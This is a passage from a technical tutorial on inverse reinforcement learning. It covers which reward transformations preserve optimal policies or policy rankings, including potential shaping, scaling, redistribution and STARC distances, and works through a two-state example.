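The proof shows that an optimality-preserving transformation leads from $R$ to $R'$ exactly when $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal actions. One could object that Skalse and colleagues have only renamed the question. They say they designed the definition to produce the link between $\Psi$ and the optimal value function.

Every "if and only if" theorem restates something, so the objection depends on whether the new statement is easier to use. The original statement is recursive, because the best action in one state depends on the optimal values of other states, which depend on the best actions there. When the optimal actions are known, the definition removes the maximum from the Bellman equation and leaves equations and inequalities that are jointly linear in $R'$ and $\Psi$.

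Using $\Psi$ to check a single reward has little advantage over the ordinary way of testing a policy. To test R2, one solves $\Psi(A) = 11 + 0.5\,\Psi(B)$ and $\Psi(B) = -1 + 0.5\,\Psi(B)$, which gives $\Psi(A) = 10$ and $\Psi(B) = -2$, and then confirms that the two unused actions score less. This is the same work as computing the value of MS and looking for an action that improves on it. Ng and Russell's inequality already gave such a test for state-only rewards in 2000.

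The linear form helps more when the reward is unknown, because a learner can use a linear-programming solver to find a reward that satisfies all the conditions. Kim and colleagues build their method on conditions of this kind and extend it to imperfect demonstrators by allowing each demonstrator's return to fall below the optimum by a stated amount. Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities directly, but the fitting rewards form a cone, so any of them can be scaled up until its smallest shortfall is 1. The learner can therefore require every shortfall to be at least 1, which restricts only the reward's scale.

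The recipe also makes it easy to sample rewards that explain the observed policy, because every draw of $\Psi$ and positive shortfalls gives one. An environment with ten states and four actions has $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, slightly more than a million. A learner that instead drew rewards at random and kept only those that fit would discard about a million draws, on average, for each one it kept.

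The learner still has to choose a distribution to draw rewards from, and Lazzati and Metelli show that an apparently neutral choice can favour some policies over others. Suppose each of the four rewards in the two-state example is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. SS is then the optimal policy in about 14% of draws, and each of the other three in about 29%. To remove this bias, they treat the recipe as a linear map from values and shortfalls to rewards, and compute the factor by which it changes volumes. The factor is 0.25 for SS, 0.5 for MS and SM, and 0.75 for MM. They then adjust the permitted range of values for each policy to cancel its factor, so that all deterministic policies have equal volume in the resulting set of rewards.

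The closed form also shows how the learner's mistakes affect the inferred reward. Suppose the learner believes that moving from A always succeeds, but it actually fails 20% of the time. For the values and shortfalls of R2, the closed form gives a reward of 11 for moving under the learner's dynamics and 9.8 under the true ones. The difference of 1.2 is the error in the average value of the next state, multiplied by the discount factor. Metelli and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains one that differs by at most this kind of error plus the shortfalls of any actions the learner wrongly thinks the expert takes.

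*Reward Compatibility* (2025) is more sceptical about feasible sets, calling the framework a "mere theoretical tool" because the sets contain infinitely many rewards and no algorithm could output them all. This is not a convincing reason to dismiss the framework, because an algorithm can output the inequalities that define a set instead. In the two-state example, two inequalities describe the whole set.

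The same paper's second, more serious argument is that learning the feasible set efficiently requires knowing exactly which actions the expert takes in every state. In large environments, this requires stronger assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning. The number of inequalities also grows with the number of states and actions, so a learner whose states are camera images could never list them all. For large problems, Kim and colleagues replace the table of values with an adjustable function, which makes the method practical but its description of the set inexact.

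## Shaping, scaling and redistribution, and changes that fall outside the class

Four simple changes to a reward function preserve its optimal policies: multiplying every reward by a positive number, adding the same number to every reward, adding a difference between "potentials" of the states at the two ends of a step, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. These are only some of the optimality-preserving transformations, and other changes that look just as harmless can alter the optimal policies.

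### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies every value and every shortfall by $c$, as doubling R1 did. Zero shortfalls stay zero and positive ones stay positive, so the optimal actions stay the same.

Adding a constant $k$ to every reward adds $k + \gamma k + \gamma^2 k + \dots = k/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every endless sequence. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ rise by this amount everywhere, so the shortfalls don't change. For example, adding 1 to each of R1's four rewards raises every value by 2.

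This argument holds only for a process that never ends. Models of tasks that do end often include a terminal state, which the decision-maker cannot leave and where the reward is always zero. The constant is not added there, so it is added more times in longer runs. Suppose a person receives a reward of -1 on every step until they leave a building, including the step on which they leave, and the discount factor is 0.5. The total discounted reward is -1 for leaving at once and -2 for staying forever. If we add 2 to the reward for each of these steps, the totals become 1 and 2, so the best policy changes from leaving at once to staying.

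### Potential shaping

Potential shaping uses a function $\Phi$ (phi) that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The name comes from physics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the added term to a force field in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. Over the first $n$ steps, the added terms have the discounted total

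$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes: each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts it again. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, so shaping changes the return of an endless sequence by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state is already settled when the decision-maker makes its first choice, so no policy can gain or lose by the change. The value of a state falls by $\Phi(s)$, and so does the value of every action in it. The two cancel in the shortfall:

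$$[V^*(s) - \Phi(s)] - [Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)] = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

In the two-state example, let $\Phi(A) = 2$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$.

| State | Action | R1 | Added term | Shaped reward | New $Q^*$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A | move | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | stay | 2 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | move | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

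Under R1, moving from A earns 1 more than staying. Under the shaped reward, both actions earn −1, and the only reason to move is that B is worth 4 and A is worth 1. Shaping has shifted part of the incentive to move from the immediate reward to the value of the next state, but the demonstrator behaves the same way under both rewards.

A constant shift is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. Setting $\Phi(s) = -k/(1-\gamma)$ for all states adds $k$ to every reward. Skalse and colleagues require terminal states to have zero potential, so a constant shift does not count as potential shaping in tasks that end.

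Shaping began as an aid to ordinary reinforcement learning. A designer adds extra rewards to help the learner find good behaviour sooner, but doesn't want them to change which behaviour counts as good. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping for this purpose in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Klassen's course slides on that paper (2016) describe how Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

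Klassen reduces the problem to a short track without discounting, where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every forward step, going forward gives 2 and going back gives −1, so a cyclist who shuttles back and forth gains 1 on every round trip and never needs to finish. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track give the same forward bonus but also subtract 3 for each step back, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

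If the designer chooses $\Phi = V^*$, every state's optimal value becomes zero. Each action's expected reward is then the negative of its shortfall (−1.5, 0, 0 and −2.5 for R1), so the decision-maker only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. Designers usually can't do this, because knowing $V^*$ means having already solved the problem, but Klassen suggests using a rough estimate of $V^*$.

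If two rewards have the same shortfalls, shaping each by its own optimal values produces the same expected rewards. Either reward can therefore be turned into the other by shaping, together with redistribution where the next state is uncertain. Jenner and colleagues instead represent each group of rewards connected by shaping with the member that has the smallest sum of squares. With all transitions weighted equally, the representative of R1 is −0.8, 0.1, 1.3 and −0.6. Comparing these representatives prevents two learnt rewards from looking different merely because of their potentials.

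Later work let the potential depend on more than the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a version by Devlin and Kudenko in which $\Phi$ also depends on time, and the sum still telescopes. Potentials that depend on the action need more care, because they lower the values of different actions by different amounts. Under R1, moving from A is worth 3 and staying is worth 1.5. If moving has a potential of 2 and staying has none, the shaped values are 1 and 1.5, so the learner must add the potentials back before comparing the actions. The same paper reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any reward signal into action-dependent potentials, and that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. The basic guarantee also assumes that $\Phi$ stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for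 Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or related guidance during training.

### Redistribution across next states

When an action can lead to several next states, its reward may depend on which one occurs. Successor-state redistribution changes these rewards while keeping their average, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes:

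$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

The reward enters the Bellman equation only through this average, so $Q^*$ does not change. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other kind of change to the reward preserves all of $Q^*$.

Suppose again that moving from A fails 20% of the time. R1 gives 1 for the attempt, whatever the outcome. A reward of 2 for reaching B and −3 for failing has the same average, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. So does a reward of 0 for reaching B and 5 for failing. Somebody who hates to fail, with the −3 reward, would therefore choose the same actions as somebody who enjoys failing, with the 5. The difference matters only when the chance of failure changes.

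In the original two-state example, each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution cannot change the reward for any outcome that occurs. The definition still lets the reward for an impossible outcome take any value. For example, the reward for choosing to stay at A but landing at B could be a million, and no behaviour in this environment would reveal it.

### How much of the class these changes cover

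In terms of the recipe for constructing rewards that fit, each named change corresponds to a particular choice of $\Psi$ and the shortfalls.

| Change | New optimal value $\Psi(s)$ | New shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $c > 0$ | $cV^*(s)$ | $c$ times the old ones |
| Add $k$ | $V^*(s) + k/(1-\gamma)$ | unchanged |
| Shape by $\Phi$ | $V^*(s) - \Phi(s)$ | unchanged |
| Redistribute | $V^*(s)$ | unchanged |

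Shaping alone can produce any $\Psi$, but no combination of the four can change the ratios between the shortfalls. Every combination applied to R1 keeps the shortfalls for staying at A and moving from B in the ratio 3 to 5. R2 also makes MS the only optimal policy, but its shortfalls are 0.1 and 3, so no combination can turn R1 into R2.

If we count only expected rewards, shaping contributes one free number per state and scaling contributes one more. When the optimal policy is unique and at least one action is suboptimal, shaping and scaling together span $|\mathcal{S}| + 1$ dimensions, while the whole class has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$. That is three of the four dimensions in the two-state example, but only 11 of 40 with ten states and four actions. The remaining dimensions change how bad the suboptimal actions are relative to one another, which is why the optimal policies do not determine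 the policy order.

### Why potential shaping once looked like the only safe change

The 1999 theorem seems to contradict this count. Ng, Harada and Russell considered a fixed function $F(s,a,s')$ that a designer adds to a reward $R$. They called $F$ potential-based if some $\Phi$ satisfies $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for every state, action and next state. For discounted problems, their theorem has two halves:

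- If $F$ is potential-based, the optimal policies under $R + F$ are exactly those under $R$, whatever the dynamics and whatever $R$ is.
- If $F$ is not potential-based, there are some dynamics and some reward $R$ for which no optimal policy under $R + F$ is optimal under $R$.

Going from R1 to R2 adds 4.9, 10, −3 and −10 to the four rewards. This change is not potential-based, because it alters the shortfalls, but MS remains the only optimal policy.

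The 1999 theorem requires safety under every possible dynamics and for every original reward, whereas an optimality-preserving transformation only has to work under the known dynamics. Explanations of how the two results fit together usually mention only the dynamics, but the rewards matter too. For example, a tenth of R1 is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which still makes MS optimal. Adding the same four numbers gives 4.9, 10.1, −2.8 and −10. Staying at A for ever is now worth 9.8, more than any plan that moves, and the best choice at B is to go back to A. The only optimal policy is SM, the worst policy under R1, although the dynamics haven't changed.

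Knowing the dynamics alone gains us little. Suppose $F$ must be safe for every original reward under one known set of dynamics. It must then be safe for the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under $F$ alone. All the shortfalls of $F$ are therefore zero, and the recipe gives its expected value as $\Psi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\Psi(s')$. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = -\Psi$, up to redistribution. The much larger class appears only when the original reward is also fixed.

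Someone designing a shaping term needs it to work before anyone has solved the task, often without knowing the dynamics. IRL is used to find which rewards are consistent with one demonstrator's behaviour in one environment. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether adding the difference between two of these rewards to a third would change the optimal behaviour.

The same explanation applies to scaling. Doubling a reward preserves its optimal policies under all dynamics, yet it is generally not potential shaping. The 1999 theorem doesn't rule this out because the term added by doubling depends on the reward. For R1, the term is 0, 1, 2 and 0. Adding the same term to −R1 would produce the all-zero reward and make every policy optimal.

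Jenner and colleagues show why a term $F$ that is safe for every reward must be potential-based. Suppose that all infinite sequences starting from the same state $s$ have the same discounted total of $F$, and call that total $-\Phi(s)$. Separating out the first step gives $-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$, which rearranges to the formula for potential shaping. So if $F$ is not potential-based, two sequences from some state must have different totals. Consider an environment where the decision-maker can choose between them. If the original reward gives a slightly higher return to the sequence with the lower total of $F$, adding $F$ makes the other sequence better and changes the optimal policy.

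The second half of the 1999 theorem assumes that any action could lead from any state to any other, but a designer usually knows more about the dynamics. In a grid world with unknown walls, for example, the agent cannot jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential shaping is still the only safe additive term if, for any two possible next states of a state, a different action could lead to each. The two-state example meets this condition even though its dynamics are completely known.

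### Keeping the order of the rewards is not enough

Skalse and colleagues note that raising or lowering individual rewards without altering their order does not in general preserve the optimal policies, even if every zero reward stays at zero.

The problem does not appear under R1, because MS remains optimal under any rescaling that keeps R1's rewards in the same order. Suppose instead that, in the same two states, the reward is 1 for staying at A, 3 for staying at B and 0 for moving from either state. Staying at A for ever is worth 2. Moving to B gives no reward on the first step, but B is worth 6, which is discounted to 3, so MS is optimal. If the reward for staying at B is lowered to 1.5, the order of the rewards is unchanged, but B is worth only 3. Moving there is then worth 1.5, so the best choice at A is to stay.

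Any value above 2 would have kept MS optimal. The square root of 3 is about 1.73, so even taking the square root of every reward to model diminishing returns changes the optimal policy. The order of the rewards shows that a step at B is better than a step at A, but not whether it is better by enough to make up for the step that earns nothing.

Random outcomes cause the same problem even when rewards are not delayed. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain, another earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, and both lead to the same future. The gamble is better on average, by 1.5 to 1, but after taking square roots of the rewards it is worse, by about 0.87 to 1. By varying the odds, one can construct a choice that depends on exactly where the middle reward lies between the other two. A rescaling that never changes the optimal action in such choices must preserve these relative distances, so it can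 only multiply all rewards by a positive constant and add a constant.

### When the reward has fewer inputs

The reward functions so far may depend on the state, the action and the next state. In many models the reward depends on fewer of these, and Skalse and colleagues examine how this affects the four named changes. Scaling and constant shifts always remain possible. Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the reward then cannot vary with the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that Ng and Russell's analysis and the one by Cao and colleagues could not capture the ambiguity due to redistribution, because their rewards did not depend on the next state.

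Restricting the reward to depend only on the state and action can reduce the available potential shaping, because the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ contains the next state. In a deterministic environment, every potential remains available because the state and action determine the next state. In a stochastic environment, Skalse and colleagues count only the potentials for which the term does not depend on which next state occurs, and conclude that less shaping is available.

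That conclusion holds for the formula as written, but one can replace $\Phi(s')$ by its average over the possible outcomes. Suppose moving from A fails 20% of the time, with $\Phi(A) = 2$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$ as before. Shaping R1 gives −1 for a successful move and 0 for a failed one. A reward of −0.8 for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, has the same average and therefore the same shortfalls. Restricting the reward to states and actions leaves just as much ambiguity about expected rewards, and removes only the ambiguity about how the reward depends on the outcome.

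If the reward depends on the state alone, shaping is much more restricted, because it must add the same expected amount for every action in a state. In the two-state example, the actions at A lead to different states, so $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$ must be equal, and shaping can only shift the reward by a constant. Other environments allow more than a constant shift. If the state includes the day of the week and every action leads to the next day, $\Phi$ can differ between days, because no action affects which day comes next.

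With state-only rewards, MS is the only optimal policy in the two-state example exactly when B's reward is higher than A's. Scaling and a constant shift can turn any such pair of rewards into any other, so a learner who sees MS would know the reward except for its unit and zero point. This doesn't carry over to larger environments. With three states, the reward consists of three numbers, and scaling and a constant shift account for only two dimensions. If a deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward, it remains so after any small enough change to the three numbers, including changes that scaling and shifting can't produce.

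Skalse and colleagues consider the choice of the reward's inputs mostly a formality for somebody writing down a task, because extra states can record the information that the reward needs. But a learner may have no data about such states, so by restricting the inputs it assumes that the demonstrator doesn't care about anything else. If the demonstrator has R2, that assumption is false, and the learner wrongly infers that the demonstrator likes B.

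## Why the ranking of the other policies is lost

Shaping, scaling, constant shifts and redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies, and Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that no other change of reward does. The larger class of transformations that preserve the optimal policies can also change how bad one mistake is relative to another. A learner who has seen only optimal behaviour therefore knows which policies are best, but usually not how the rest compare.

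### When two rewards rank every policy alike

By the theorem, two rewards rank policies in the same order under given dynamics and discount factor if and only if some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and successor-state redistribution turns one into the other. This includes constant shifts, which are a form of potential shaping.

One direction follows from what these changes do to the expected return. Redistribution leaves it as it was, and scaling a reward by $c$ and then shaping it by $\Phi$ gives

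$$J'(\pi) = c\,J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

for every policy. For example, doubling R1 and then shaping it with $\Phi(A) = 2$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$ turns the returns of MS, SS, MM and SM from 3.5, 2, 1 and 0 into 6, 3, 1 and −1.

The other direction is more surprising, because a ranking contains no numbers. The policy order covers policies that randomise, which makes it much more informative than the order of the four deterministic policies alone. For example, the policy that always moves at A and tosses a fair coin at B is worth 2 from either state under R1, so it ties with SS. Raising the reward for moving from B from 0 to 0.5 lowers that action's shortfall from 2.5 to 2. The deterministic policies keep their order, but the coin-tossing policy now returns 2.3 and beats SS, which still returns 2. Any other change in the ratio of the two shortfalls would also break the tie.

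Skalse and Abate compare this with utility theory, where a person's preferences among all possible lotteries determine a utility function up to its unit and zero point. Randomised policies play a similar role to the lotteries. The match is inexact because some probability distributions over sequences of states and actions do not come from any policy.

By the theorem, two rewards rank policies in the same order exactly when the shortfalls under one are a fixed positive multiple of those under the other, because shaping and redistribution connect all rewards with equal shortfalls. A learner therefore needs the ratios of the shortfalls to know the order. Optimal behaviour shows only which shortfalls are positive, whereas a learner can infer the shortfalls themselves from noisy behaviour under the usual models.

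In an appendix, Skalse and Abate mistakenly write that two rewards connected by an optimality-preserving transformation have equal optimal advantages, which would make their shortfalls equal too. R1 and R2 are a counterexample. The error doesn't affect the argument, because it relies only on the two rewards having the same optimal actions.

The start distribution does not appear in the theorem, although the policy order depends on it. The shortfalls are the same wherever the process begins, so two rewards that order the policies the same way under one start distribution also agree under every other. This requires that the process can reach every state. If it could never reach some state, no policy's return would depend on the choices there, and the shortfalls in that state could not be inferred from the order. Skalse and Abate avoid this case by removing such states from the model.

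### Three rankings that fit the same behaviour

In the two-state example, suppose the learner has seen MS and knows the demonstrator would use every optimal action. Then staying at A and moving from B must have positive shortfalls, which we call $a$ and $b$. As before, each policy's loss compared with MS is the sum of its discounted shortfalls.

From A, SS loses $a$ at every step, for a discounted total of $2a$. It loses nothing from B, and each state is the start half the time, so its average loss is $a$. MM loses $b$ on every second step. Its discounted total is $b + b/4 + b/16 + \dots = 4b/3$ from B and half of that from A, so its average loss is $b$. SM loses $2a$ from A. From B it loses $b$ on the first step and then $2a$ discounted by one half, for a total of $a + b$. Its average loss is therefore $(3a+b)/2$.

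SM's loss is always greater than SS's, because $(3a+b)/2$ is more than $a$ whenever both shortfalls are positive. The position of MM depends on the ratio of $b$ to $a$:

- If $b$ is less than $a$, the order is MS, MM, SS, SM.
- If $b$ is between $a$ and $3a$, the order is MS, SS, MM, SM.
- If $b$ is more than $3a$, the order is MS, SS, SM, MM.

R1 gives the middle order and R2 gives the last one. A third reward, R3, gives the remaining order. It assigns −1.5 for staying at A, 1 for moving from A, 2 for staying at B and 2.4 for moving from B. The two actions of MS earn the same rewards as under R1, so the optimal values are still 3 and 4. Staying at A once is worth −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, a shortfall of 3, and moving from B once is worth 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9, a shortfall of 0.1.

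| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | MS | SS | MM | SM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1 | 2.35 |
| R3 | 3 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | −1.05 |

A demonstrator would follow MS under any of these rewards. If MS were unavailable, someone with R1 would prefer SS to MM, while someone with R3 would much prefer MM, which is almost as good as MS under that reward.

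Knowing the right action in each state is not enough to rank flawed policies, as a comparison of SM and MM shows. SM makes the wrong choice in both states. Correcting its choice at A turns it into MM, but under R2 this lowers the return from 2.35 to 1. Moving from A is optimal for a policy that then stays at B, but MM goes straight back to A and repeatedly incurs the large penalty for moving from B to A, whereas SM incurs it at most once.

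Some pairs of policies do have a settled ranking. Let $n^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, which is its occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$. The loss of $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} n^\pi(s,a)\,\text{shortfall}(s,a).$$

If the learner knows only that certain shortfalls are positive, it can conclude that one policy beats another only when the better policy takes none of the suboptimal actions more often than the worse one, and takes at least one of them less often. Otherwise, a large enough shortfall for a single action would reverse the ranking. The learner can rank SS above SM, because SS stays at A less often and never moves from B. It cannot rank MM above SM, because although MM never stays at A, it moves from B twice as often.

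The test becomes harder to pass as the environment grows. With ten states, four actions and a unique optimal policy, there are 30 suboptimal actions, counted separately in each state. To rank two flawed policies, the learner would need one of them to take none of those 30 actions more often than the other does. The learner can still conclude that the demonstrator's policy beats both, and that making one mistake less often is better if nothing else changes. But in most environments, changing how often a policy makes one mistake also changes which states it visits, and so how often it makes the others.

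### A picture of the possible policies

In the two-state example, we can draw the solid that the occupancies of all policies form. Each policy has four discounted counts, one for each action in each state. These counts satisfy one equation per state, because every visit to a state comes either from the start or from a previous step. The two equations leave two counts free, so we can plot each policy as a point in a plane. The horizontal axis is the discounted number of stays at A, and the vertical axis is the discounted number of moves from B.

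| Policy | Stays at A | Moves from B |
|---|---|---|
| MS | 0 | 0 |
| SS | 1 | 0 |
| MM | 0 | 1 |
| SM | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The solid is a flat quadrilateral here, with these four policies at its corners. The coin-tossing policy lies on the edge between MS and MM, at a height of 0.6.

A policy with coordinates $x$ and $y$ has a loss of $ax + by$. This is linear, so policies with equal returns lie on parallel straight lines. The arrow with components $a$ and $b$ is perpendicular to these lines and points in the direction in which the return falls fastest. Since MS is at the lower left corner and both shortfalls are positive, the arrow can point anywhere between straight right and straight up. These directions form the cone of rewards for which MS is optimal. A learner that observes MS can infer that the arrow lies in this cone, but not where in the cone it lies.

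The order of the policies depends on the arrow's exact direction. R3's arrow is about 2 degrees above the horizontal, R1's is at 59 degrees and R2's is at 88. As the arrow turns upwards from R3 to R2, the lines of equal return turn with it. At 45 degrees they are parallel to the line from SS to MM, and these two policies swap ranks. At about 72 degrees they are parallel to the edge between SM and MM, and MM drops to last. The randomised policies swap ranks continuously throughout the turn, so every direction produces a different order.

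The picture also explains the harder half of the policy-order theorem. If two rewards rank all policies alike, they produce the same ties and so the same lines of equal return. Their arrows must point in the same direction, so their shortfalls are proportional. Scaling one reward makes the shortfalls equal, and shaping and redistribution then turn it into the other.

The argument works in larger environments only if the set of policies has enough dimensions. If all the policies in the drawing lay on a single line, many different arrows would rank them in the same way. Skalse and Abate rule this out by proving that the set of discounted counts has $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ dimensions whenever the process can reach every state. This equals the number of suboptimal actions when the optimal policy is unique, so there is one dimension for each shortfall.

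With ten states and four actions, the arrow has 30 components and so 29 independent ratios. Observing a unique optimal policy doesn't fix any of these ratios, and each can be as large or small as we like.

### When optimal behaviour does settle the order

Skalse and Abate also prove that the problem is almost universal. Unless the environment has exactly one state and two actions, then for any dynamics and any discount factor there are two rewards that have the same optimal actions but different policy orders. (The theorem takes for granted that there are at least two actions, because with one action there would be only one policy to rank.)

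Their proof is a short counting argument. In each state, any set of actions except the empty one can be the set of optimal actions, so there are

$$(2^{|\mathcal{A}|} - 1)^{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

possible patterns of optimal actions. For the two-state example this is nine. But an environment with more than one state or more than two actions has infinitely many possible policy orders, such as one for each direction of the arrow. A finite number of patterns cannot distinguish infinitely many orders, so at least one pattern must be compatible with several.

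The argument is valid, but it does not show which observations leave the order of the other policies undetermined. That depends on the number of suboptimal actions, again counting each action separately in each state. If there are two or more, the observations do not determine the ratio of their shortfalls, so they do not determine the order either. If there is only one, the better of two policies is the one that takes that action less often, with later uses discounted. If there are none, all policies tie.

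This explains the exception. Suppose a café offers only soup and salad, and a customer orders soup every day. Salad is the only suboptimal action, so the learner can rank every policy by how often it chooses soup. If the café also offers pie, the learner can't tell from the same orders whether a day of salad would be better or worse than a day of pie. The same thing happens if a second state offers its own choice, as in the two-state example, where the learner can't tell whether a mistake at A is worse than a mistake at B.

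Ties between optimal actions can also leave only one suboptimal action. Suppose a customer behaves optimally and uses every optimal action. If they sometimes order soup and sometimes salad, but never pie, they must like soup and salad equally and pie less. This is one of the special cases that Skalse and Abate mention. In another, the demonstrator uses every action in every state, so the learner can conclude that all policies are equally good.

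Under the tied reward from the two-state example, both actions at A are optimal, so $a$ is zero and the arrow in the drawing points straight up. This fixes the arrow's direction, so the learner can work out that MS and SS tie for first place, followed by SM and then MM.

Five of the nine patterns in the two-state example determine the order of the policies: the four with a tie in exactly one state and the one with ties in both. Such exceptions make up a smaller share of the patterns in larger problems, because their number grows far more slowly than the total. In general, only $1 + |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ patterns have at most one suboptimal action. For ten states and four actions, that is 41 out of about 577 billion.

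Skalse and Abate call these cases marginal. Optimal behaviour settles the order only if nearly everything ties, and in such a task there is little to learn about what the demonstrator wants. Ordinary ties may be common in real tasks, but they do not help much. Suppose a commuter has 20 equally short routes to work. She could also turn back at any corner, which would make her walk longer, and she never does. The learner cannot compare the shortfalls of these dozens of suboptimal actions, so it cannot tell whether she would mind a wrong turn near home more than one near work.

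### How far apart the remaining rewards can be

Two rewards that rank policies differently may disagree only about policies that are almost equally good, so it is useful to measure how much they differ. Ordinary distance between the reward numbers is a poor measure. If R1 is divided by 1,000, the result is very close to its own negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying R1 by 1,000 gives a reward that is far from R1 but ranks policies identically.

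Skalse and Abate instead use a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. A STARC distance first replaces each reward with a standard representative, which is the same for rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. It then divides each representative by its size, which removes differences of scale. Finally, it measures how far apart the results are. Two rewards that rank the policies in the same order are equal after the first two steps, so their distance is zero. By the policy-order theorem, all other pairs have a positive distance.

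For most purposes, Skalse and Abate choose the same representative as Jenner and colleagues, the one with the smallest sum of squares. Dividing R1's representative by its length, the square root of that sum, gives about −0.49, 0.06, 0.79 and −0.37. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their scaled representatives, so it ranges from 0 to 1, with a reward and its reversal at distance 1.

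STARC distances have a direct connection to bad decisions. Suppose the true reward is $R$ and someone compares policies using $R'$ instead. They switch from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ is at least as good under $R'$. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss from such a switch is at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \leq U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R, R'),$$

where $J$ is the return under the true reward, $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: some switch that looks acceptable under $R'$ really does lose that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for keeping the worst possible loss small.

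In this example, R1 is the true reward and R3 is the substitute, and they are 0.45 apart. One policy always stays at B and mistakenly stays at A on 2 out of 31 visits. Under R3 it returns 3.4, exactly as much as MM, so switching to MM seems to lose nothing. Under R1 the switch lowers the return from 3.45 to 1. This loss of 2.45 is 70% of the range between the best and worst policies' returns, and no other switch allowed under R3 would lose more.

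Skalse and Abate describe how much an observation leaves open using the diameter of a set of rewards, which is the largest distance between any two of its members, or the limit that such distances approach. The lower diameter is the smallest diameter of any group of rewards that share a pattern of optimal actions, and the upper diameter is the largest. For the optimality model, they prove that the lower diameter is 0 and the upper diameter is greater than 0, again except with one state and two actions.

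The lower diameter of 0 means that at least one pattern settles the policy order completely, and the proof uses the pattern in which every action is optimal. It does not measure how often a learner will encounter such a pattern. In any environment outside the exception, the groups with a diameter of 0 are exactly those with at most one suboptimal action, and all of these need ties.

The positive upper diameter shows that some patterns leave room for disagreement about the order of the policies, but not how much. The diameter's exact size depends on the dynamics, the discount factor and the chosen STARC distance. Skalse and Abate did not calculate it and think it would be quite difficult to do so. They expect it to be large in most cases, because rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies very differently.

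In the two-state example the calculation is manageable, and it supports their expectation. After the first step, every reward that makes MS the only optimal policy is a combination of two fixed lists of numbers, with $a$ and $b$ as the weights:

$$a \times (-0.7,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) \;+\; b \times (0.1,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ -0.3).$$

The most distant rewards in the group are those with one weight close to zero. Their representatives point almost 103 degrees apart, a distance of about 0.78. R2 and R3 are nearly that far apart, at 0.76. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.78 for the rewards that make SM the only optimal policy, 0.80 for MM and 0.41 for SS.

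The upper diameter for this environment is therefore about 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the opposite order. Observing SS leaves the least open because its corner of the quadrilateral is the widest, so the fewest directions make it optimal. That is also why SS was rarely optimal when Lazzati and Metelli drew rewards at random for their comparison. A learner who observes SS would know more about the order than one who observes MS, but a distance of 0.41 still allows different rankings of the other three policies.

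## When only the demonstrator's own path is seen

Real data are trajectories, which record only the states the demonstrator entered and the actions it took there. Suppose the two-state process always starts at B. A demonstrator with reward R1 never leaves, so its trajectory is the same whether it would have moved or stayed at A. A learner therefore cannot tell MS from SS, even with unlimited data of this sort.

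### Fixing the optimal actions in some states only

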